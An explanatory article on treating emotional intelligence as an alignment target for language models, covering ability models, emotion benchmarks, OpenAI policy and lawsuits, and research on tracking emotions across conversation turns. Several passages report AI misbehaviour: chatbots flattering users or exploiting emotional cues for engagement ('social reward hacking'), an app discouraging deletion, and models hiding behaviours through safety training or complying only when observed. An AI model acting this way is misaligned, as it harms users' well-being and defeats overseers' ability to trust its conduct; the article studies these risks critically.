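# Emotional intelligence as an alignment target for large language models

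## What is emotional intelligence, and what would it be in a language model?

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions and to use them in thinking. Psychologists developed the concept to describe how some people are better than others at working out what a friend feels and what to do about it, much as some are better at arithmetic. In the 2020s researchers began to apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some propose making it an alignment target, meaning a property that developers train and test for so that a model acts as it should. Whether it is a sensible target depends partly on what the ability is in people and how much of it makes sense for a machine.

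### The ability model and its test

Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed the concept of emotional intelligence in 1990, and in 1997 they sorted the problems it covers into four branches. *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016) revises their model and defines emotional intelligence as the ability to reason soundly about emotions and related information, and to use emotions to think better.

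Perceiving emotions, the most basic branch, means recognising feelings in oneself and in other people's faces, voices, words and behaviour. Its harder tasks include spotting false expressions. Using emotions means letting feelings help one think, for instance by doing detailed work when sad and creative work when happy. Understanding emotions includes naming them, working out their causes and consequences, and knowing how one tends to turn into another, as anger can turn into satisfaction. Managing emotions means judging whether a reaction is reasonable and then keeping, calming or strengthening it, in oneself or in somebody else.

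Because its proponents regard emotional intelligence as an ability, they measure it the way IQ tests measure reasoning, with problems that have better and worse answers. They use the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues describe the 2025 version, which has 83 scored items of twelve types, in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*. For example, test-takers name the emotion on a face in a short video, match an emotion to its level of energy and pleasantness, predict how someone's feeling will change after an event, or read a short scene and pick the response that would produce a given emotional result.

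The standard for a correct answer is less obvious here than in arithmetic. The test's makers first argued that general agreement among test-takers could set it, but that method may fail to identify someone who sees more than the majority does. They then recommended agreement among experts, so that an option chosen by 81% of the experts earned 0.81 of a point. For the new version, eight psychologists worked from manuals summarising the research, debated the items they disagreed on, and removed those with no clear answer.

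The evidence that the four branches are four separate abilities is mixed. In a sample of 3,000 American and Canadian adults, a statistical model with four factors fitted the answers best. But understanding and managing emotions correlated at 0.91, where 1 would make them statistically indistinguishable, and the scale for using emotions (now renamed "Connecting Emotions") had a reliability of only 0.56, against 0.70 to 0.75 for the other three. By 2016, the test's makers had found no strong evidence that using emotions was a distinct ability. It seems safest to treat the branches as they did by then, as a way to classify problems rather than the mental abilities used to solve them.

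### Trait and mixed models

Mayer, Caruso and Salovey receive royalties from the test, so an outside view is useful. O'Connor, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence*, reviewed the widely used instruments and were fairly critical of the ability tests. Scores on these tests overlap heavily with IQ, and some theorists doubt that the tests measure anything else. The scores also only weakly predict outcomes such as job performance.

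The two main alternatives are trait models and mixed models. Trait models treat emotional intelligence as part of personality, covering how a person usually behaves in emotional situations and how capable they believe themselves to be. Researchers measure it with questionnaires that ask people how far they agree with statements about themselves. Mixed models add social skills and workplace competencies to these traits. The best known is Daniel Goleman's, which includes motivation and self-control alongside empathy. His 1995 bestseller made the term "emotional intelligence" famous. Some mixed measures also collect ratings from a person's colleagues.

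O'Connor and colleagues recommend a trait questionnaire for most purposes, but an ability test is a better choice for a language model. Questionnaires depend on self-knowledge, and people have little of it in this area. In the MSCEIT 2 sample, self-rated and tested emotional intelligence were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). A chatbot's rating of its own empathy deserves even less trust, because training shapes that rating just as it shapes the chatbot's other text. The trait tradition does, however, preserve a distinction that ability tests miss, between what someone can do at their best and what they ordinarily do.

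### Two ways to describe an emotion

Any test of emotional intelligence needs a vocabulary for emotions. One option is to place each emotion on two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how activated the person is). In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) asked 36 students to sort 28 emotion words into eight categories and then arrange the categories in a circle, with opposite feelings facing each other. Ten students produced exactly the order Russell had predicted. With pure pleasure at 0 degrees and pure arousal at 90, "happy" falls at about 8 degrees, "excited" at 49 and "astonished" at 70.

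Coordinates like these let researchers give credit for near misses. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on 200 real conversations between people and chatbots, uses them to give a model partial credit for guessing "nervous" when the person reported "jittery".

Describing an emotion with two numbers also loses important distinctions. "Afraid" and "angry" are side by side on Russell's circle because both are unpleasant and agitated, but a frightened person and an angry one need quite different replies. The older alternative is to sort emotions into a few basic categories, each with its own typical signals and function. Paul Ekman, a leading advocate of categories, surveyed 248 emotion scientists in 2014, and 60% replied. *What Scientists Who Study Emotion Agree About* reports that 55% of respondents regarded both descriptions as basic, while 18% chose dimensions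 alone and 16% chose categories alone. Those who accepted categories agreed strongly on only anger, fear, disgust, sadness and happiness. Only 28% of them included envy, 9% pride and 6% gratitude, which makes the categories awkward to apply to conversations, where all three are common.

Russell noticed that the dimensions earlier studies found beyond pleasure and arousal seemed to concern people's beliefs about what causes an emotion or what follows from it. So knowing what a feeling is about helps to tell fear from anger.

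### How developers make a chatbot

Several stages of training shape how a chatbot handles emotion. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely next time. The text includes novels, forum quarrels and advice columns, so a fair amount of it concerns what people feel and why. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant, so it may well follow a request for help with another request.

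Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Developers still train the model to predict text, but the text now consists of example requests with good answers. The model learns to respond to a request, where before it would only have continued the text.

Preference training then rewards replies that people prefer, or that a model predicts they would prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. A rater may like a reply for its warmth, meaning its friendly and caring manner, whether or not it shows any understanding of the person. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) suspect that current preference training favours the phrasing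 of empathy over reasoning about emotion. However, their evidence comes from comparing nine finished models, which cannot isolate the effect of one training stage.

### Four capacities in one conversation

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have been promoted. In their next message, they mention that their sister has not called since hearing the news. In the third, they write, "Anyway, it's fine. Can you help me write the announcement?"

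Taken alone, the third message is a routine writing request in a neutral tone. The user's feeling about the sister is a hidden emotion, one that a speaker does not state and may disguise, so a listener must infer it from context. A good reply depends on four capacities, following EICAP, a taxonomy of emotional intelligence for language models.

- Emotion tracking is keeping an estimate of the person's emotional state and revising it at each turn; here the model would carry forward both the pride of the opening message and the probable hurt of the next, and would not reset to "calm" on the strength of "it's fine".
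- Cause inference is working out which event or thought brought the emotion about; here the model would connect the hurt with the sister's silence, not with the new job or the chore of writing.
- Appraisal is a person's own evaluation of what an event means for their goals, who is responsible and whether they can cope, and a model appraises well when it reconstructs that evaluation; here, perhaps, that good news feels smaller because someone important has not shared it, and that the user can do little about it tonight.
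- A fitting reply suits the person's state, its cause and what they need, and stays truthful; here the model would write the announcement, perhaps with one light remark about the sister that the user is free to ignore, and would not declare that she is jealous, which nobody in the conversation knows.

It may really be fine. The sister could be travelling, and the user could have mentioned her in passing. Tracking therefore gives only an estimate, and the remark should be easy to ignore.

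### What a model can do and what it does

A researcher can test how a model handles this conversation in two ways. The first is to paste in the three messages and ask how the writer feels about the sister. Many models would probably answer "hurt". The second is to send the messages as a user would and read the reply, which might be a cheerful draft thanking "my wonderful family for celebrating with me". The same model could give both responses, which would show that it can infer the writer's feelings when asked but did not use that inference unprompted.

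Psychologists call this gap in people the difference between maximal and typical performance. One of the principles Mayer and colleagues set out in 2016 is that intelligence tests measure potential better than they measure everyday conduct, and that many able people fail to use their ability when it would help. O'Connor and colleagues note that ability tests predict typical behaviour less well than trait questionnaires do.

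Researchers can observe a model's typical behaviour directly by running conversations with it, so they don't need a questionnaire. Lv and colleagues tested nine models on both questions with a correct answer and open-ended dialogue. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, came second on the questions but eighth in English dialogue and last in Chinese dialogue. The dialogue ranks are based on judgments of which of two replies was better, so they reflect the judges' taste as well as the models' skill. Still, a drop that large is a reason to treat the two measurements separately.

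### Matching the capacities to the branches

The four capacities do not correspond one to one with the four branches of the ability model.

| Capacity | Nearest branch | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion tracking | Perceiving | Following a change from one turn to the next also draws on understanding, which covers likely transitions between emotions |
| Cause inference | Understanding | Hardly at all: the branch includes determining what came before an emotion |
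| Appraisal | Understanding | The branch concerns the situations likely to elicit emotions; the capacity concerns one person's view of one event |
| Fitting reply | Managing | The branch aims at a desired emotional outcome; a reply must also be truthful and do the task, and sometimes no feeling needs changing |

Understanding thus covers two capacities and part of a third, while using emotions has no counterpart. Benchmark designers have also had trouble with that branch. Lubrano and colleagues, who call their own mapping pragmatic, match it with yes-or-no judgments about a chatbot's behaviour, which are quite different from letting a mood guide one's thinking.

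Using emotions, for example by saving the detailed work for a sad afternoon, requires having them, and so do the parts of perceiving and managing emotions that concern one's own feelings. Whether language models have feelings is an open question, but the four capacities do not depend on the answer because they concern what a model does with what a person has written. A reader can check whether a reply took account of the sister's silence without deciding whether the model felt anything about it. Lv and colleagues assume that language models lack subjective experience, but their scores would be the same if that assumption were wrong.

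## Why make emotional intelligence an alignment target?

The argument for making emotional intelligence an alignment target has four premises:

1. People bring distress to chatbots.
2. What they ask for often differs from what they need.
3. A model that misreads them can harm them while following their instructions.
4. Greater general capability may not remove the misreading.

If these premises are true, developers have a reason to train and test for emotional intelligence directly instead of waiting for the next model to have it. Some have much better support than others.

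### How well the premises hold up

People have confided in chatbots for as long as chatbots have existed. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that played a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues retell the story in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) to show that people can become attached to a machine that isn't clever.

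*Introducing AttuneBench*, a post by the benchmark's makers, cites 2025 research by McBain and colleagues which found that roughly 13% of young adults in the United States use language models for mental health support. Figures for AI companions, chatbots that people treat as a friend or partner, are higher. All Tech Is Human's *AI Companions* cites research by Common Sense Media in which 72% of teenagers had used one and 52% were regular users. But people also use companions for creative roleplay, so those figures are a poor measure of distress. The 13% figure is better evidence, and it is enough to support the first premise.

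The gap between what people ask for and what they need is harder to measure, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, illustrates it with invented examples. One user has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. Another feels incredible after two nights without sleep and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. OpenAI marks replies that simply name a shop or list flights as violations. The bad reply about the rope sympathises with the user before recommending hardware stores, but it misses the possible risk of suicide.

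Invented examples show that what people ask for can differ from what they need, but not how often this happens. AttuneBench comes closest to measuring it. All eleven models in its first run were 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points better at predicting how the chatbot in a conversation had behaved than at predicting what the person wanted from it. However, people can be wrong about what would help them, so what they want may also differ from what they need. The word "often" in the second premise is therefore a guess. "Sometimes, and occasionally with a life at stake" would be easier to defend and would weaken the argument only slightly.

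The claim that misreading does harm is now, in a way, before the courts. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states allege that ChatGPT promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also cite some models' sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the cost of accuracy or the users' interests) and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and make them dependent.

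OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In its statement, included in Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company also lists parental controls and break reminders and offers to work with states on industry-wide rules. Uko reports in *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* that 42 attorneys general are gathering information in a wider investigation and have made no finding of wrongdoing.

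Even if the states proved everything they allege, the cases would support the third premise only in part. A model that developers trained to be agreeable could detect a user's despair and agree with it anyway. Changing its training incentives might fix this, but improving its ability to read emotions would not. The premise does apply to a model that failed to discourage a suicide because it missed the signs, though the two failures can look identical from the outside.

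The evidence on the premise about general capability is mixed. AttuneBench tested eleven models that were among the most capable available at the time, though newer ones have since replaced several. Five of them ranked possible replies, on average, in the opposite order to people's preferences. All eleven were worse at tracking the emotions of participants who reported a mental health diagnosis, with the average score falling from 0.310 to 0.202. A weakness with this group is worrying, although a human reader might also find these participants harder to follow.

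OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show, however, that general reasoning ability can help. In 2025 the company was sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. That October it updated its faster model, GPT-5 Instant, which then matched the reasoning models on these conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* credits work with more than 170 mental health experts and reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65–80%. The company defined "unsatisfactory" itself, and the figures come from its internal evaluations and clinician review, as Search Engine Journal notes. Still, this suggests that targeted training can quickly give a faster model abilities that developers might otherwise get only from a slower, more capable one.

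### What OpenAI already asks of its models

OpenAI sorts the rules in the Model Spec by who can change them. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, but a user-level rule is a default that users can adjust, as can developers who build products on the model.

Two of the root rules in the October 2025 version concern emotion. The rule on self-harm, delusions and mania requires a model to respond supportively when the context strongly suggests that someone is in danger, even if they have not said so, which in effect requires it to detect hidden emotion. The model must also acknowledge a feeling without endorsing a false belief behind it. If a user is stressed because they think television newscasters are reading their mind, the model can respond to the stress but must not supply reasons why the newscasters might be targeting them. The other rule, on real-world ties, forbids any relationship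 that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human ones. For example, a model may keep a lonely user company but may not say it longs to hold them.

The guidance on ordinary mental health conversations has only user-level authority. In these conversations, OpenAI wants its models to acknowledge feelings and help people feel heard before trying to fix anything. The models should avoid diagnoses, unrealistic reassurance and pretending to know what the user is going through, so they have to infer what someone feels without claiming to know it.

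OpenAI has written some of this down and also trains for it. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes detailed guides to good and bad replies that the company uses to teach its models and track their performance before and after release. The guides cover psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts and unhealthy attachment to the model, so emotional conduct is already an alignment target in these cases. In August 2026 OpenAI also clarified its principles on how models should relate to teenagers.

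The user whose sister has not called fits none of these categories, and most emotional conversations are probably more like that one than like a crisis. In these conversations, the model has only its general defaults to guide it. The strongest practical reason for a broader target is therefore everyday misreadings, which do less damage each time but presumably happen far more often.

### Socioaffective alignment

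The argument so far treats a person's needs as fixed and the model's job as finding them, which Kirk and colleagues think is wrong for anyone who talks to a chatbot regularly. In the usual picture of alignment, developers specify what people want (the reward function) and then collect feedback on whether the model delivers it (the reward signal), and both are supposed to come from outside the conversation. But a long relationship with a chatbot can change what a person wants and how they judge the chatbot, so the model helps shape the standard by which people assess it.

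They call their alternative socioaffective alignment, which means aligning a system with human goals while allowing for the influence that the system and its user have on each other. They worry most about "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, a chatbot uses social and emotional cues to get longer conversations, more disclosures or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training that maximises approval can produce flattery.

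Kirk and colleagues then describe three conflicts within a single person. Someone may want comfort now but benefit later from being challenged. They may want advice from a system that knows them well but also want their choices to remain their own. An AI companion may relieve their loneliness at first but make it easier to avoid other people later. Kirk and colleagues link these conflicts to competence, autonomy and relatedness, the basic psychological needs in self-determination theory.

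This argument is mostly conceptual, supported by scattered cases such as Replika chatbots that discouraged users from deleting the app. As the authors point out, much of the research on how people respond to computers comes from single sessions, which cannot show preferences changing over months, so they call for studies of real use over time. Even without those studies, the argument shows a weakness in the simple case for emotional intelligence, because a model could read a person perfectly at every turn and still leave them worse off after a year.

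### Could the same skill serve manipulation?

A model that can tell when someone is lonely can use that to comfort them or to sell them something. People are more likely to take advice from those they feel close to, and fraudsters already exploit this. Kirk and colleagues cite British police figures that put losses from romance fraud at £94.7 million. On this view, training models for emotional intelligence makes them more useful to manipulators.

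The best reply is that protecting people requires the same skill. A model that cannot recognise loneliness cannot take care not to exploit it. A model can also manipulate people it doesn't understand well, since flattery requires little understanding of the person being flattered. But this reply succeeds only if developers also control how a model uses what it infers. A model trained to prolong conversations would be more dangerous if it were good at reading emotions. The Model Spec bans psychological manipulation, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising for users' benefit, not for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The states allege roughly the opposite, and we cannot tell which is true from a written policy alone.

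The psychologist Sherry Turkle argues in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) that people who bond with a machine begin to think it is alive and loves them, a related worry that does not require a manipulator. Researchers in the article describe chatbots as offering "pretend empathy" and cite parents whose children believe there is a person inside the phone. This criticism is more about what chatbots express than what they infer. A model that inferred how the user felt about their sister, and used this only to write a more tactful announcement, would offer little pretend empathy.

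### Is it only a matter of style?

Another objection is that emotional conduct is a matter of product design. Users differ in how chatty they want an assistant to be, and OpenAI lets them adjust ChatGPT's warmth and emoji use in its personalisation menu. Several of the company's 2026 updates also adjusted tone. If users' preferences differ, calling one manner "aligned" seems to turn a preference into a safety standard.

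This is largely right for warmth, leaving aside whether making a model warmer also makes it less accurate, but it is much less convincing for understanding. No setting should determine whether a model notices the danger in the question about the rope. OpenAI's arrangement reflects this, since it lets users adjust warmth from a menu but puts the self-harm rule at root level.

The promotion announcement falls somewhere in between. Whether to mention the sister is partly a matter of taste, and a user who wants only the draft should be able to get just that. But a draft that thanks the whole family for celebrating contains a mistake about the user's life, and a terser style would not correct it.

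### Good behaviour without character

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) raises the most philosophical objection. Aristotle distinguished virtuous people, whose feelings and reasons agree when they do the right thing, from "continent" people, who do it against their inclinations. For Aristotle, virtue is a *hexis*, a stable disposition to feel and act appropriately as circumstances change. Zare accepts that language models contain internal representations of emotion that affect their behaviour, but argues that they lack anything like this disposition.

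According to Zare, emotional character would require three further things. The system would need something at stake for itself, such as a battery that can really run out. Its past would have to change how it evaluates things, not just give it old messages to retrieve. It would also need a model of itself that connects this history to lasting values. Without these, a fitting reply may come from understanding the reasons for it or from a shortcut that works only during testing, and evaluators cannot always distinguish the two from outputs alone. Zare cites experiments in which hidden behaviours survived safety training, and others in which a model complied selectively when it inferred that it was being observed.

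Zare's distinction between an agent's situation and the agent's estimate of it fits emotional intelligence especially well. Zare treats the quality of that estimate as part of practical wisdom. Two models could follow the same policy for comforting grieving people, and one could still fail because it did not detect that the user was grieving. When both happen to give the same reply, we can't tell from their outputs which one detected the grief.

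The best reply is to accept the point about testing but reject the demand for character. Outputs are an incomplete guide to dispositions for every alignment target, including honesty, so that limitation is no special reason to give up on emotional intelligence. Zare also calls behavioural evaluation indispensable, and concedes that the need for the three conditions is "argued rather than demonstrated". Meeting them would not make a system safe either, because character can be bad, and a machine with something of its own at stake might put its survival ahead of its user.

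Developers can draw a more demanding kind of test from the objection. In one that Zare proposes, researchers disturb a model's internal state for a sustained period, stop, and check whether it returns to responding appropriately in contexts that do not repeat the original prompt. They compare it with a second model that behaves the same way under ordinary evaluation but acquired the behaviour differently, for example through a prompt instead of training. If both recover equally well, the test has not distinguished a disposition from compliance. Even a clear recovery would not show that the disposition was good, so someone would have to judge that separately.

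### Three possible targets

People who favour emotionally intelligent models may have different aims. One is for the model to estimate what someone feels, and why, as accurately as possible. AttuneBench tests part of this by comparing predictions with participants' own labels. Most of the claimed benefits of emotional intelligence require accurate understanding, but on its own it is only a capability, which would also be useful to a fraudster.

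Another aim is to satisfy users. This is the easiest aim to measure, because people will readily say which reply they prefer, and preference training already rewards it. *Introducing AttuneBench* calls what the user wanted "the whole point" of an emotional conversation. That seems right for someone who wants to vent before bed. But it seems wrong for the sleepless user with plans for Iceland, who would probably rate an assistant highly for making the booking quickly.

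The third aim is to serve users' longer-term interests, which is what "need" means in the argument. It is also the hardest to test, because researchers would have to follow people for months and decide what counts as being better off. A model that pursued this aim too confidently could end up nagging users or making decisions for them. OpenAI's guidance tries to avoid this by leaving large decisions to the user. If someone asks whether they should break up with a partner, the model should help them think about what has changed rather than answer for them. Kirk and colleagues similarly suggest that a system might use evidence and sound argument to help people change their behaviour, if they want that help.

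A good result on one of these targets is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model could recognise the signs of mania, still book the flight to Iceland, and receive a five-star rating.

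## How does a model track emotion across turns and find its cause?

Emotion tracking uses everything a person has said so far. A simpler method labels each message separately, much as a program sorts product reviews into good and bad. This works when people state their feelings outright but fails when the meaning of a message depends on an earlier one, as in the conversation about the promotion.

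### Carrying a feeling forward

Suppose we score each of the user's three messages for valence, from −1 (very unpleasant) to +1 (very pleasant). The promotion might score +0.8, the sister's silence −0.5, and the "it's fine" message +0.2 (these scores are invented). On its own, the last message suggests the user is mildly content.

A simple tracker blends the new reading with the old one. If it gives the previous turn's −0.5 a weight of 0.6 and the new reading a weight of 0.4, the estimate becomes:

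0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.30 + 0.08 = −0.22

The user now comes out as slightly unhappy, which is probably nearer the truth.

This rule handles abrupt shifts badly. If the sister then rings and the user's next message scores +0.9, the estimate rises only to 0.6 × (−0.22) + 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ +0.23, which is too low for someone who is delighted. A smaller weight on the past would fix this, but then a single "it's fine" would largely erase the earlier hurt from the estimate. Mixed emotions are a problem too, since pride and hurt can average out to a neutral score. The score also doesn't record what the user is hurt about.

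Researchers have built trackers that avoid some of these faults. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) treats a conversation as a series of lasting emotional phases, because labels for single utterances obscure them. Its statistical model is "sticky": it tends to stay in one phase rather than jump at every message. *Aura* (2026) describes a system that keeps probabilities for the user's possible states and updates them during the conversation. After the third message, such a system might put 60% on hurt, 30% on "really fine" and 10% on annoyance (again, invented numbers), which describes a listener's knowledge better than −0.22 does.

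A common shortcut is to assume that a person's next emotional state depends only on the current one (a first-order Markov assumption). Tan, Xiong and colleagues use it in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* to evaluate chatbots that give emotional support. They wrote 328 distressing situations and 1,152 events that make matters worse, such as a family gathering where relatives compare the user with more successful peers. The chatbot never sees the event and has to infer it from the user's next message. The assumption makes the calculations manageable, but their states are only positions on a scale from negative to positive. A calm user and a user who hides hurt by writing calmly could therefore be assigned the same state, though their feelings a minute later may well be quite different.

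A language model need not follow any rule of this kind. It receives the whole conversation as input each time it replies, as long as the text fits in its context window, so it can in principle use any earlier message. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Emotion recognition in conversation

The closest established research task is emotion recognition in conversation, in which a system names the emotion of each utterance in a dialogue. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues, 2026) examines four popular datasets. MELD and EmoryNLP come from the television series *Friends*, DailyDialog contains everyday exchanges between two people, and IEMOCAP contains scripted and improvised two-person scenes.

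The language models received the target utterance and everything before it, but were not trained on the datasets. The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds) and has a perfect score of 100. Weighted F1 averages the scores for the different emotions, counting common emotions more heavily. Four people also relabeled 200 utterances from each dataset. Kappa (κ) measures how far the human labels agree, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

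| Dataset | Conversations | Neutral utterances | Weighted F1 on original labels (four models) | Human agreement (κ) | Accuracy if any human label counts (eight models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 151 | 23% | – | 0.27 | 70–88% |
| EmoryNLP | 897 | 30% | 32–39 | 0.14 | 74–93% |
| MELD | 1,432 | 48% | 53–63 | 0.43 | 79–93% |
| DailyDialog | 13,118 | 83% | 63–77 | 0.29 | 81–97% |

The DailyDialog scores are less impressive than they look because most of the dataset is neutral. If its test portion is as neutral as the whole, a program that always answered "neutral" would get a weighted F1 of about 76, higher than three of the four models. None of the four scored above 16 on fear. On MELD, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72 on neutral utterances but only 33 on fear. Training on the dataset doesn't seem to fix this. A purpose-built system in *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for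 Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) scored 81 on MELD's neutral utterances and 31 on its fearful ones. These systems are therefore weakest on fear, one of the emotions a supportive chatbot most needs to notice.

Some of the apparent errors are disagreements about the right answer. When Ben Khalifa and colleagues counted the original label as a fifth opinion, at least four of the five labels matched in only 35% of cases, and most of those were neutral. When they accepted any label a person had chosen, the models did far better, as the last column of the table shows. That standard is generous, because if five people choose three different labels out of seven, a random guess has a 43% chance of being right. Even so, the models still missed fear and disgust, usually in favour of more common emotions, so ambiguity explains many of the errors but not the weakness on rare unpleasant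 emotions.

None of these models was among the strongest of 2026, so a newer one might do better. But a stronger model can't resolve disagreements among the new annotators, who were all labeling other people's emotions. Lubrano and colleagues avoid this problem by having participants label their own emotions.

### What makes a turn hard to read

Emotions usually persist from one utterance to the next, so a system can do fairly well by assuming that the emotion hasn't changed. In *When to Call an LLM*, Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues (2026) tested how much worse systems do when it has. On IEMOCAP, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3 on turns where the emotion stayed the same and 47.3 on turns where it shifted. A conventional classifier they trained on the dataset fell further, from 68.7 to 46.4, losing its large lead and scoring slightly below GPT-4o-mini.

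Sarcasm is hard to detect because the words suggest the wrong emotion. If the user had written "Great, my sister is obviously thrilled for me", a model that relied on vocabulary would find two signs of joy. Ben Khalifa and colleagues did not test sarcasm separately, but they found that people disagreed most often about EmoryNLP utterances with unclear or multiple intentions. Hidden emotion gives a model even less evidence, since "it's fine" contains no word that reveals the feeling. In DailyDialog, utterances with a negation or an exclamation mark produced the highest error rates, around 45–50%.

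In a conversation among several people, the model needs a separate estimate of each speaker's emotions, because the same event can please one and upset another. Even in a private chat, the user may describe someone else's feelings, such as a sister's, and the model has to avoid attributing them to the user.

Text also leaves out the speaker's voice and face, so *EmoS* (2026) includes test conversations in which the user's tone changes more than their words do. In *VowelPrompt* (2026), adding descriptions of how the speaker's vowels sounded raised GPT-4o's score on IEMOCAP by up to 7 points.

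### How much the earlier turns help

Seeing earlier turns sometimes helps a model recognize emotion. *VowelPrompt* reports that GPT-4o's weighted F1 on IEMOCAP rose from 41.0 with the utterance alone to 53.6 with its context. On MELD, however, the gain was under 3 points, and a small Llama model's score fell from 48.7 to 42.1. Earlier turns contain distractions as well as clues, and a weaker model may be unable to tell them apart.

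Most of the benefit also comes from fairly recent turns. *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2026) varied the number of preceding turns from 0 to 200 for a small neural network that classified IEMOCAP utterances into four emotions. The utterance alone gave F1 scores of 61 to 70, depending on the emotion, and most of the improvement came from adding the most recent 10 to 30 turns. This could mean that distant history rarely matters, or equally that it rarely matters in these particular scenes, in which two people act out one situation. IEMOCAP contains nothing like the case of the sister's silence, which might come up again after three weeks.

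Six of the twelve earlier methods listed in *DiaRelay* (2026) read later turns or the full dialogue before labelling an utterance. Such a system can label "it's fine" as sad if the user later writes "I just wish she'd called". A chatbot has to reply to "it's fine" before seeing the later message, so scores from these systems overstate what live tracking can achieve.

### Long conversations and memory

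The evidence that models lose track of feelings as a conversation gets longer is weaker than it first appears. Udayagiri and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini scored 63.3 on turns with little conversation before them and 51.8 on turns that came after at least fifteen others. They connect this drop with the known tendency of language models to lose track of earlier context. But they showed the model only a five-turn window, so it had no long history to lose track of. Later turns may be harder, or they may depend on earlier ones that the model never saw.

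*The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports a cleaner test of the effect of extra length. It placed unrelated text, either question-and-answer pairs or other people's chatbot conversations, before questions from a test of emotional understanding. Both additions substantially lowered the scores of two small models, GPT-OSS 20B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the questions still contained everything needed to answer them. Extra length can therefore hurt performance even when the model has nothing new to remember.

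Larger models do better on some tasks with long text. *LongEmotion* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short emotional passages hidden in unrelated text, with an average total length of about 30,000 tokens. GPT-5 correctly identified the emotion 74% of the time and GPT-4o 50%. In another task, the models saw several passages, all but one of which expressed the same emotion, and had to find the exception. GPT-5 succeeded only 23% of the time, and no model scored above 25% without extra help.

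The second task used much shorter texts, averaging about 4,100 tokens, so length was probably not the main obstacle. The models had to compare emotions across passages, and noticing a shift during a conversation requires a similar comparison. However, in the passages, people wrote about their worries during the Covid pandemic. Such writing probably mixes fear, sadness and anger, which would make the choice of "the odd one out" debatable. The result is a reason for concern about tracking, although the task did not measure tracking directly.

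When a relationship with a chatbot lasts for months, the whole history may no longer fit into the model's input. Developers then add a memory system, software that saves notes about the user and retrieves the relevant ones later. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemEmo*, tested five of these systems on histories averaging more than 2,000 turns. The systems had to:

- extract each emotion, with its strength and its target;
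- decide whether a new message should change what they had stored;
- answer questions such as why the user was upset ten months ago;
- notice when new information contradicted old information.

No system scored above 45% overall. This poor result reflects the memory software as much as the models' grasp of emotion, because a model can't reason about a feeling that the software failed to save. A system could resolve a conflict by overwriting the old note, tagging it or keeping both. Keeping both is clearly right for the promotion, where the user can be proud of the job and hurt by the sister at once, but the averaging rule can't do this.

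Memory also helps a model interpret the current message. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-MBER*, point out that a short, polite reply can hide disappointment or distance that only earlier sessions reveal. Their benchmark contains conversations over several sessions between a student and a teacher or counsellor. The model has to interpret one message, identify the earlier turns that support its reading and explain the connection. Some items contain too little evidence for a confident answer, so the benchmark also tests whether a model invents hidden sadness. They conclude that memory helps by letting a model select the relevant history, not by supplying more of it. Some of the researchers work for a company that develops a memory product, so independent confirmation would be useful. *ES-MemEval* (2026), which also covers long-term emotional support, concludes that explicit memory is essential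 for reducing made-up details about the user.

### Finding the cause

Once the model recognizes that the user is hurt, it must still work out why. If the user had written "I'm upset because my sister hasn't called", the model could find the cause stated in the text. In the actual conversation, the user mentions the sister's silence but never says that it hurts, so the model must infer the connection. If the user had written only "Anyway, it's fine", the model would have to infer the event as well. It must also distinguish causes from things the user merely mentions, such as the announcement.

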